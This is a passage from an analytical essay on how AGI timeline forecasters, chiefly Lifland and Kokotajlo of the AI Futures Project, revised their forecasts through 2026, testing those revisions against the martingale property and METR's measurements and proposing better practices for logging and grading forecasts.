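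The count doesn't reflect the size or timing of the moves. The twelve-year move recorded in January 2024 counts the same as the one-year move in April 2025. The July 2022 and January 2024 medians are also 18 months apart, so any reversal between them would not appear in the count. Each year without AGI should push a median later, so the moves toward earlier dates understate how much Lifland changed his mind.

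His stated reasons are better evidence of underreaction than the count is. According to the AI Futures Project's list and its later updates, he named new evidence about AI for six of the ten changes. Five of these moved his forecast to an earlier date, after the MATH and MMLU results, probably GPT-4, the RE-Bench scores, the faster time-horizon trend and METR's study of Anthropic. The sixth moved it later, in July 2025, when METR's experiment found that AI slowed programmers down. If the directions were coin flips, at least five of six would match about 22% of the time, so this doesn't prove much either. But the moves to earlier dates were also much larger, and a forecaster who keeps getting large surprises in one direction probably started by assuming too slow a trend.

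Kokotajlo's medians show a similar pattern: they moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. The two men work together and use the same models, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### Kokotajlo's round trip

The case for overreaction is strongest for Kokotajlo. His median was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later. By November 2026, the group's forecasts implied a date in 2027 or 2028. In 22 months, his forecast had moved about four years later and then most of the way back. Someone who had ignored all the news since January 2025 would have nearly the same date.

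Measuring this movement requires the probability of a fixed event, here AGI by the end of 2027. All the probabilities in the table are assumptions. The one for April 2025, when his median was 2028, is about 40%, and the others were chosen to fit his January 2026 median and the group's range of 35–65% in November.

| April 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 | Total movement | Fall in uncertainty | Highest chance of such a round trip for a rational forecaster |
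|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 35% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 43% |
| 40% | 15% | 60% | 0.27 | 0.00 | 18% |
| 40% | 10% | 65% | 0.39 | 0.01 | 10% |

In the middle row, the movement is

(0.40 − 0.15)² + (0.15 − 0.60)² = 0.0625 + 0.2025 = 0.265

Uncertainty was 0.24 at both the start and the end, so all of this movement is excess. A rational forecaster who starts at 40% should accumulate 0.24 of movement on average by the time the answer is known, and Kokotajlo would already have exceeded that with a year still to go.

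The last column comes from the martingale property. A rational forecaster at 15% will later reach 60% at most 25% of the time (15 ÷ 60). A fall from 40% to 15% is a rise in the chance of no AGI from 60% to 85%, which can happen at most 71% of the time (60 ÷ 85). Both moves can therefore happen at most 18% of the time.

That is mildly suspicious but far from proof, especially since Kokotajlo attracts attention partly because his dates have moved so much. Among several forecasters who all update correctly, one or two will probably make revisions like these. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, the middle row's total will reach about 0.63, but a rational forecaster could move even that much up to 7% of the time.

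The calculation also leaves out the smaller revisions of 2026. If Kokotajlo's probability rose from 15% to 25% in April and to 30% in August before reaching 60%, total movement falls from 0.27 to 0.17, because the squares of several small steps add up to less than the square of one large step over the same distance.

The November forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown, which may also explain some of the apparent movement. If there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI past 2027, the 60% becomes 45%, and the middle row's movement falls to 0.15.

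Kokotajlo also had different reasons for moving his date in each direction. He moved it later because of other forecasters' arguments and slow progress compared with AI 2027, and earlier after measurements of coding and of Anthropic's progress. Someone reacting to the latest release would have moved earlier after an impressive model and later after a disappointing one. Only GPT-5 fits as the disappointing model, and he had already moved his date once before it came out.

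### Releases and the trend already forecast

A release should change a forecast only if it differs from what the forecaster already expected.

| Event | Next published changes | Was it news? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Kokotajlo, 2029 to 2027 | Probably little, since Metaculus dates had been falling for most of the year |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Lifland, 2050 to 2038, recorded ten months later | Yes for Lifland, but apparently not for Kokotajlo |
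| o1 and o3, December 2024 | Lifland, 2035 to 2032; Kokotajlo, 2027 to 2028 | Neither man named them as a reason |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Kokotajlo, 2028 to the end of 2029 | Behind AI 2027, but not behind the older trend |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Both about a year and a half earlier | Well above trend, but with a very wide error range |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Both about half a year earlier for AC | Above trend |
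| METR's report, November 2026 | All the authors much earlier | Yes, according to their own model |

The match with ChatGPT's release is weaker than it looks. Kokotajlo's median fell in the month after the release, but the AI Futures Project connects the fall with his joining OpenAI. Its list dates that move to both early 2022 and late 2022, so readers can't use it to separate the effect of the new job from the effect of ChatGPT.

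The response to o1 and o3 counts against the idea that forecasters were following the latest release. These were the first prominent "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lifland moved his forecast three years earlier that month, but he cited his own early model and RE-Bench. Kokotajlo kept his date in January and pushed it back by a year in February.

GPT-5 shows why the baseline matters. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that the best measured time horizon had risen from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes since the previous Christmas, even though many people thought AI progress was slowing in 2025. That is about two doublings in a year, or one every six months, which is slightly faster than the longer-term rate of one every seven months.

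Progress in the same year was slower than AI 2027 predicted. The scenario's time-horizon model, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, implied almost three doublings in the first year. The actual number was two, or about 70% of the expected pace, close to the 65% that the authors later calculated. Because they had expected the faster pace, it was reasonable for them to move to later dates in 2025. The same move would have been a mistake for someone who had expected the old seven-month doubling trend to continue.

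### Opus 4.6 and the April 2026 revision

METR estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few left that could show the limit of its abilities. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

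Lee gives GPT-5, released six months before Opus 4.6, a horizon of about three hours. The AI Futures Project's January doubling time of 5.5 months would have predicted

3 × 2^(6 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 6.4 hours

for February 2026. The estimate of 12 hours was nearly twice that, but 6.4 hours was inside METR's interval. Opus 4.6 alone was therefore weak evidence against the old doubling time. The AI Futures Project also used METR's revised test suite and results for two other new models, which made the case for a shorter doubling time stronger.

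Opus 4.6 was also Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the time horizon he thought AC would need. A long measured horizon is evidence that AI is improving quickly, but it doesn't by itself show that AC needs a shorter horizon. Using the same model for both changes therefore risks counting the same evidence twice. Lowering the requirement could be justified separately if AI turned out to be more useful at a given horizon than expected.

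Greenblatt found some evidence of this. On programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, he estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when he had expected about four times, according to Redwood Research. Such a long horizon would help a company automate work that a computer can check, but it is much weaker support for lowering a requirement that covers everything software engineers do.

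The next measurement supported the April revision. The time horizon would have been about eight hours in spring 2026 at the old rate, and 12 hours at Kokotajlo's new rate of one doubling every four months. METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

That result caused much excitement but little change in forecasts. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes a wave of alarmed posts and objects that the figure covers only software tasks, at 50% reliability. He adds that Mythos was not far off trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Three months later, Lifland and colleagues, who wrote AI 2027, published a revision of only about half a year, saying their timelines "got slightly shorter".

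### Moves that came from repairing a model

Four of Lifland's ten changes came at least partly from work on his own models. Two of them made his date earlier, in December 2024 and April 2025. The other two, in July and November 2025, were the only changes of the ten that made it later. His only other recorded reason for a later date was METR's finding that AI slowed programmers down.

A correction can be fully justified and still fail the martingale test. When Lifland fixed an error in July 2025, the change showed that his April date was wrong given what he already knew, but not whether he gives news too much weight.

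Repairs can still be biased. People look for errors most carefully when a result seems wrong to them, so a forecaster who thinks a date is implausibly early will tend to find the errors that make it too early. AI 2027 repaired its model towards later dates in 2025, when progress seemed slow, and in November 2026 was looking for why the model had been too slow. Both repairs could be right, but an outsider could be more confident of this if the forecasters had searched equally hard for errors in the other direction.

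### A result with less than a 4% chance

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7x AI speed-up from METR's report. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the report is a surprise if taken at face value.

A surprise that large can justify multiplying another probability by as much as 25. But an unlikely result has three possible explanations: the unlikely event did happen, the model's probability for it was too low, or the measurement is wrong.

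Bayes' theorem shows how to weigh them. Suppose that in August a forecaster had 80% trust in the model and gave a 20% chance that it was too slow, in which case a speed-up of at least 1.7x had a 30% chance. The forecaster's overall chance of such a speed-up was then

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 30% = 9.2%

Suppose also that a study like METR's would indicate a speed-up of 1.7x or more in 70% of the cases where the true speed-up is that large. The remaining input is how often it would do so when the true speed-up is smaller. All the inputs except the 4% are invented.

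| Chance of such a finding if the true speed-up is lower | Chance the speed-up is real, with full trust in the model | Chance it is real, with a 20% allowance for model error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59% | 78% |
| 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 20% | 13% | 26% |

For the 10% row, the last column is

(0.092 × 0.7) ÷ (0.092 × 0.7 + 0.908 × 0.1) = 0.0644 ÷ 0.1552 = 41%

The reliability of the measurement matters more than anything else in this table. METR's caution suggests that the false-alarm rate wasn't tiny. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's whole acceleration, including the part unrelated to AI, was only 1.3x. According to La Nación's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, METR also warned that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better. But METR based its judgement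 on interviews and internal data as well as the index, and had evidence that the public can't see.

The authors calculated their earliest date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), February 2027, by treating the 1.7x estimate as exact, so it doesn't account for this uncertainty. They said their conclusion was conditional on METR being right, and their final forecasts were less extreme than this result.

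thezvi quotes Lifland telling his readers that his median for SAR had been about 2030 and was now 2027. Suppose SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if the 1.7x speed-up is real, and a 20% chance on his earlier view. His new probability is then 67% if he is 78% sure of the speed-up, 45% if he is 41% sure, and 36% if he is 26% sure. On these assumptions, he can think SAR more likely than not by then only if he thinks the speed-up is more likely than not to be real. A reader who took METR's caveats more seriously would end up near thezvi's own view, which was somewhat below 50%.

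### Does a large update reveal an earlier mistake?

thezvi argues that anyone who made a major update on METR's report had already made a mistake in their estimates. He says he made only minor changes, because he had already taken the companies' own statements seriously. In his later post he asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, and says they should have made many of these updates months before.

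A large forecast revision can be reasonable, because the martingale property allows large moves after rare events. It indicates a forecasting error if the event wasn't rare given what people knew, so judging a revision depends on what was public and when.

In July 2026, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much coding agents had raised researchers' productivity at Anthropic. He used the company's statement that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before. He found a gain above 2x with every model he tried, but noted that others at METR disagreed with him.

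A gain of 2x per researcher isn't a 2x gain in progress. If labour and computing power matter equally, so that

speed of research = √labour × √computing power

then doubling labour makes research about 1.4 times as fast. A speed-up of 1.7x would require researchers to be about 2.9 times as productive. Kwa's result set only a minimum, so it made 1.7x more plausible without showing that it had happened.

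Stronger evidence came after the August forecast. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to thezvi. Anthropic's later Haiku 5.5 card gave an acceleration of 1.7x, which, like METR's 1.9x, includes causes other than AI. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, the AI speed-up was already about 1.5x (1.7 to the power of 0.8). The same calculation with METR's 1.9x gives just under 1.7x.

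METR therefore added little to the headline number, but it did provide an outside check, an estimate of AI's share and a judgement that nothing obvious would stop progress in the following year. AI 2027 could have revised its forecast partway in September or October, based on Anthropic's own documents. It may have waited out of distrust of a company's account of its own progress, which is a sensible reason to make only a partial revision but doesn't justify making none.

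But well-informed people were surprised. thezvi himself reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had said beforehand that he would radically shorten his timelines if AI really made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, meaning that it helped as much as having everyone work four hours for every hour on the clock, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He thought this very unlikely. Their surprise makes it hard to say that the information was obvious, although it could also mean that the same group of people had underreacted together.

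### Sceptical replies and OpenAI's figures

METR's redactions drew the first objections. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of a runaway intelligence explosion who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence. Mother Jones also describes METR's links to Anthropic, which offered one co-author a job during the study. The co-author declined. Under METR's updated rules, someone in that position would have to withdraw from the work.

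McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The analysis doesn't appear to be out yet, so the public can't compare it with METR's reading of the data.

Other sceptics accept the acceleration but doubt that AI caused it. Naam notes that Anthropic had been behind its competitors, so some of its faster progress was catching up. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If AI caused 40% of a doubling in pace instead of 80%, it would have sped up progress by about 1.3x, roughly what Greenblatt had expected.

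After the AI 2027 authors had revised their timelines, OpenAI published figures that also suggest faster progress. Its internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024, compared with a ratio of 1.9 at Anthropic. The comparison is loose because Epoch AI's estimate covers the whole industry rather than OpenAI's earlier pace.

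OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. Under the formula above, that means a research speedup of about 1.3x. The answer about computing power implies about 1.2x. Anthropic's staff had said they were 12 times as productive, which would give 3.5x.

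The questions were different, and asking people to name a price may make them more careful than asking how much faster they feel. The two companies may also differ. But a forecaster who expects AI to speed up research at every leading company should lower their estimate after seeing OpenAI's figures. Suppose results this modest are 30% likely if the 1.7x speed-up at Anthropic is real and 70% likely if it isn't. Someone who was 78% sure of the speed-up should then drop to about 60%, and someone who was 41% sure should drop to about 23%.

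Some findings in OpenAI's report count against the sceptics. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for work that takes a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that takes four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks had probably changed as staff learned what to delegate. People still supplied nearly all the main ideas behind its latest models, although one researcher who thought he had better judgement than the AI doubted this would last.

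Naam and Greenblatt also disagree about how well tests predict this kind of work. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought the time horizon on a company's ordinary internal tasks was two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly. By November, Naam had calculated a 33-fold gap at OpenAI, at 80% reliability, and found that it was growing. If Naam is right, the horizon trend behind the April revision describes tests much better than AI research. This problem would affect the November revision less, because most of its methods don't use time horizons, but METR's index also consists of well-specified tasks.

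### Agreement that rests on the same data

In 2026, several forecasters moved their timelines earlier, but these revisions are not fully independent of one another because much of their evidence comes from METR. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons in April and METR's study of Anthropic in November. Greenblatt also works with METR's doubling times. Todd converted Anthropic's index scores into METR's time horizons to estimate that the best AI could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

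Forecasts that extrapolate from METR's time horizons share any error in them, so adding more such forecasts wouldn't reveal it. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human completion times from a small and biased sample of its own peers. If those people took twice as long as typical skilled programmers would, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and every forecast that extrapolates from the horizons to a fixed requirement would be too early by one doubling, or about four months at recent rates.

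The loss of information can be large. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size and each pair has a correlation of r, they are worth

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent forecasts. Five forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 2.3.

People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements. When METR first published its time-horizon study in 2025, many readers thought it confirmed that AGI would come within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts but otherwise showed little about AGI. OpenAI's and Google's records of their own staff's work are a more independent check, because they don't use METR's tasks or timings. So far, these records have given less support to a date in 2027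 than METR's data have.

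## What would good revision practice look like?

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that forecasters who revise often and in small steps tend to be more accurate. The study covered 515 people who worked alone on 481 questions in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions were about world politics, and half closed within 81 days. The researchers measured each person's revising habits on a random half of their questions and their accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions couldn't produce the link by itself.

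They measured accuracy with the Brier score, 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the person gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

| Typical revisions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

"Small" here means below the median of 19 percentage points. "Frequent" means more than 1.6 forecasts per question, counting the first, so a person could qualify by revising most of their forecasts once.

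People who made small revisions were already more accurate with their first forecast and had less to correct. People who revised often started out no more accurate than anyone else but ended up more accurate.

Simply telling forecasters to make smaller revisions would therefore make their forecasts worse. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with each revision 30% smaller, the scores got up to 4% worse. An hour of training made revisions 12% smaller and forecasts 8–10% more accurate. The course taught base rates and how to combine sources, but it never recommended small revisions as a general rule. The researchers said in Scientific American that people can learn to update their beliefs better.

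These results may not carry over to a question that stays open for decades. Tournament forecasters saw their scores during each season and could learn from them, but AGI forecasters get no score. Small revisions also suit people whose first forecast was good. Lifland's median started at 2060, and moving it to 2027 by one year per quarter would have taken more than eight years.

How long a question runs also affects how large each revision should be. Under Augenblick and Rabin's rule, the squared movements of a forecast that starts at 50% should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question resolves. If the movement is spread evenly, each revision is about 14 percentage points for a forecast revised weekly for 12 weeks, and about 8 points for a ten-year forecast with 40 quarterly revisions.

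News about AI doesn't arrive evenly, though. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, where the data come out in a few very informative steps. METR's study of Anthropic was similar, because eleven weeks of work came out in a single publication. A forecaster who moved by eight points every quarter would overreact in most quarters and underreact in the quarter when that study was published.

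### On a fixed date or when news breaks?

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates. The second-quarter update did not come out until mid-August, because Lifland and colleagues had been busy with a new scenario and a post on regulation, and still had to finish changes to their model. The next update came out in November, five days after METR's report.

A fixed review date makes forecasters look at the evidence even when nothing dramatic has happened, and stops them from publishing only when they have something striking to announce. If the group had held a review at the end of September 2026, it could have made part of its November revision then, based on Anthropic's own document for Opus 5.5.

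But a schedule can lead forecasters to repeat old numbers without rethinking them. In the tournament, people who often re-entered their old number were slightly less accurate. Keeping to the schedule in November would also have left the old dates on the group's website for weeks after its members had stopped believing them.

The two approaches work well together. A group can review its forecast on fixed dates, publish early when something major happens, and mark the early version as provisional until the next review. Lifland and colleagues partly did this in November, when they warned of possible modelling errors and asked readers to correct them, but they didn't set a date for reporting whether the corrections had changed anything.

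### The press confusion of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast dates later, and news sites in other countries repeated the story. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reported that he now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The Japanese trade writer 一色 gave dates of May 2031 for AGI and July 2034 for superintelligence in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, and called this a delay of about four years.

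These reports set the scenario's modal year against the new model's output at median inputs. The model's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, and several newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. A comparison of each man's own AGI medians gives a smaller change:

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
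| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The AI Futures Project responded with a post listing the errors newspaper by newspaper. It objected to the mixed-up statistics and to the implication in the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror that the group was once confident about 2027. It published its modes, medians and model outputs in separate columns, and added a paragraph on uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027. It also changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. This makes the common misreading less wrong, but the page still shows one person's view by default, and showing both men's dates together would have been safer.

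The correction didn't reach everyone. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2034 that January. Neither year was his median at the time, and he had since twice moved his forecast to an earlier date.

If AI 2027 had opened with each author's median and an 80% range, reporters in January could have compared the new number with an old one of the same kind, and they would have seen that the authors already expected AGI later than the scenario depicted. The range would also have shown that 2027 was one possible year among many. It wouldn't have prevented every bad headline, because the scenario has a year in its title. 管 (2026), in *「超級智慧」摧毀人類?*, told Taiwanese readers that 2027 had been only the "most likely" year and that some of the team expected AGI later, but still compared 2027 with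 the new dates.

Reporters also had trouble conveying the reasons for the delay. 一色 cited power shortages, late data centres and limited chip supply, but the group had attributed much of the delay to a lower estimate of how much AI would help researchers before full automation.

### Old values, fixed questions and separate causes

The AI Futures Project compiled its history of old medians only after the press had confused them, and by then some of the reasons for the changes were lost. Lifland's median fell by fifteen years in two steps between July 2022 and the middle of 2024, and he wrote that he had forgotten the reasons for both. A log that forecasters fill in on the day they revise a forecast would have kept the reasons. Each entry needs the date, the exact question, the probability, the version of the model and a sentence or two of explanation.

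Forecasters should keep the question the same from one entry to the next. When they have to change it, they can answer both versions on the same day, so that readers can see how much of the shift comes from the wording. The AI Futures Project could have done this in August 2026, when it decided that its forecasts would assume no slowdown. Its supplementary materials had implied the opposite, and Lifland and colleagues edited them to match the new rule. Readers would have learned more from seeing forecasts with and without the assumption, and from being able to see the old text.

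A list of reasons for a revision is more useful if it includes how far each one moved the forecast. In April the AI Futures Project gave its reasons for moving AC about a year and a half earlier but didn't say how many months each contributed. A group with a model can estimate each contribution by changing one input at a time, although the results depend on the order of the changes. For example, a forecaster might start with ten remaining doublings of the time horizon at 5.5 months each, then shorten the doubling time to 4 months and lower the requirement by 1.6 doublings, as Kokotajlo did. The shorter doubling time accounts for 15 months of the revision if it is changed first, but 12.6 months if it is changed second.

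| Order of changes | Saved by faster doubling | Saved by lower requirement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time changed first | 15.0 months | 6.4 months | 21.4 months |
| Requirement changed first | 12.6 months | 8.8 months | 21.4 months |
| Average of the two | 13.8 months | 7.6 months | 21.4 months |

The average is a fair way to divide the credit.

The list should also say which evidence the public can check. METR concluded that growth in training compute couldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out that the public version omits the supporting evidence. A forecaster who relies on that conclusion could also publish a date estimated without it.

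### The model's answer and the forecaster's

The AI Futures Project does well at separating its model's output from its members' final judgement. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave AC a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his AC date later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He then shortened the period after AC, for much the same reasons as in January.

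Because these adjustments are public, people can judge them later. Lifland had made the same allowance for unknown mistakes in 2025. In August 2026 he thought that his own 2025 date for a superhuman coder looked closer to the truth than the model's, and he made a smaller allowance again. By November the group believed that its model had underestimated the pace of progress. Unknown mistakes can evidently push a date in either direction, and the separate figures let readers see that this allowance may have made the August forecast worse.

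The three forecasters also tried not to look at the resulting dates while they chose their inputs, to avoid steering towards the answer they already believed. But Lifland disclosed that he had seen the results of a simpler version before he set his inputs for coding uplift.

### Indicators with a stated effect

Forecasters can go further and say in advance what would change their minds, and by how much. Greenblatt did part of this in his remark about a fourfold productivity gain at Anthropic. He named an indicator and the direction his forecast would move, but not a new date.

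Forecasters could have stated in advance how they would respond to changes in Anthropic's internal index. According to 凤凰网, METR found that the index's yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29 around October 2025. Suppose a forecaster had written in August that a yearly gain above 25 points, confirmed by an outside evaluator, would double their odds of SAR by the end of 2027. In November, people could still have argued about whether METR's wide range met the condition, but they would have had much less reason to suspect the forecaster of overreacting to the news.

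The revisions forecasters promise to make in response to new evidence also have to satisfy the martingale property, which means that the probability-weighted average of their possible future forecasts must equal their current forecast. If they list only good news that would shorten their timelines, that average will be shorter than their current forecast.

A scorecard for *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, applies a similar idea to grades. Two years later, an outside reader graded eight of the essay's claims. Three were on track, including the growth in spending on AI. Two were open, including AGI by 2027, and two were too early to grade. The reader marked one as wrong. Aschenbrenner had predicted that open-source models would fade and leave American companies with a lasting lead, but good open models were only about three to six months behind.

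The grader also published conditions for changing the verdicts. The verdict on open-source models would go back to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row. This gave critics something specific to argue about. One objected that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed in the companies' lead. The grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge but kept both the verdict and its condition.

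The grader acknowledges weaknesses in the scorecard. Vague claims can be read in several ways, and the verdict on open-source models depends on choosing a broader reading. Concrete claims are also easier to grade than strategic ones, though the strategic ones may matter more. The grader wrote the conditions two years after the essay, so they bind only the grader, not Aschenbrenner.

### Rules for grading

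The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2019. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss, with a short justification. Its editors never change the original wording. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses.

The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits earn half a point. The choice matters much more for the predictions made in 2025. Two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the rate is 20% if only full hits count and 45% with half points. The editors grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat partial hits with suspicion, and publishing both rates lets readers do that.

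They found that timing was the most common problem. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It hadn't by 2019, so they marked the prediction as a miss, and they kept that grade after chips became central to American export controls in 2022. AGI forecasters should adopt this rule in particular, counting a prediction as a miss if it comes true late, because they mostly predict dates. Without the rule, they could never be graded wrong for predicting AGI too early.

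The one gap in the record is that the editors gave no probabilities for their predictions, so nobody can tell whether 33 full hits is a good result. If they had given each prediction a 30% chance, they would have expected about 21 hits, and 33 would mean they were too cautious. At 70% each, they would have expected about 48, and 33 would mean they were overconfident. The editors reasonably argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because they choose unlikely events, but stating probabilities would have made that argument unnecessary.

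AI 2027 gave numbers in advance but no rule for combining them, so the AI Futures Project chose how to average the results, and later which predictions to drop, after seeing the outcomes. A rule written in April 2025 could have set the categories, their weights and how to handle missing data. The project could still have added new measures later and scored them separately.

### Should forecasters correct for past underestimates?

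Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough, for example on MATH scores and algorithmic progress, that some correction seems natural. thezvi thinks many people's revisions in November 2026 were late corrections of earlier failures to update. Someone who expects to make another such correction next year should make it now.

Forecasters risk correcting for a bias that has already gone. A forecaster who has switched to the faster trend since 2024 has accounted for the old misses, and moving the date earlier again would correct for them twice. AI 2027 predicted much faster progress than most people expected, and actual progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in its scenario. Anyone who had moved its dates earlier to allow for the field's usual caution would have missed by more. The underestimates also come mostly from benchmarks, while Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google suggest that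 forecasters now overestimate what AI can do in real research.

The tournament data suggest that correcting for the tendency to revise too little would improve forecasts only slightly, even where that bias is well established. Atanasov and colleagues found that 65% of forecasters would have scored better on their last forecasts with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones. But making everyone's revisions 20–30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%.

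A partial correction is best when nobody knows whether a forecaster's bias persists, such as when their dates have been two years too late and there is a 50% chance that they still are.

| Correction | Error if the bias persists | Error if it has gone | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years late | None | 2 |
| One year earlier | 1 year late | 1 year early | 1 |
| Two years earlier | None | 2 years early | 2 |

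If the bias has only a 20% chance of persisting, the best correction shrinks to about five months. To estimate that chance, the forecaster can record forecasts with and without the correction on questions that resolve within a year, and see which do better. These questions should cover tasks from real work as well as benchmarks, because the bias may differ between them. The AGI forecast should show the correction separately so that readers can remove it.

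### A model revision note

The note below combines these practices, using invented numbers. The question is whether TED-AI will exist by the end of 2030, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and its wording is unchanged from the previous note.

| | 1 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by the end of 2030 | 30% | 40% |
| Median date | 2034 | 2032 |
| 80% range | 2028 to 2070 | 2027 to 2065 |
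| Model's own probability | 36% | 47% |

The forecaster's final odds are about a quarter lower than the model's on both dates, as an allowance for what the model leaves out. The allowance hasn't changed, so it explains none of the revision. The causes are these:

| Cause | Effect on the odds | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Three months passed without TED-AI | × 0.93 | 28.5% |
| An outside evaluator reported faster progress at one company | × 2.0 | 44% |
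| The forecaster fixed an error that had exaggerated growth in computing power | × 0.84 | 40% |

The note uses odds because the factors multiply to the same total in any order, while the percentage points each cause adds depend on which causes were counted before it.

The note then says what would reverse the change. A second evaluator will report on a different company by June 2027, and the forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will also find faster progress. If it does, the probability will rise to 50%. If it doesn't, the forecaster will withdraw the factor of 2.0, and the probability will fall to 25%. The two results average out to today's figure, apart from the effect of the months that pass in between:

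0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

A reader who disagrees can change one line and recalculate. For example, someone who distrusts the first evaluator's redacted evidence might use a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.0, which gives a probability of about 29%, almost the same as in September.
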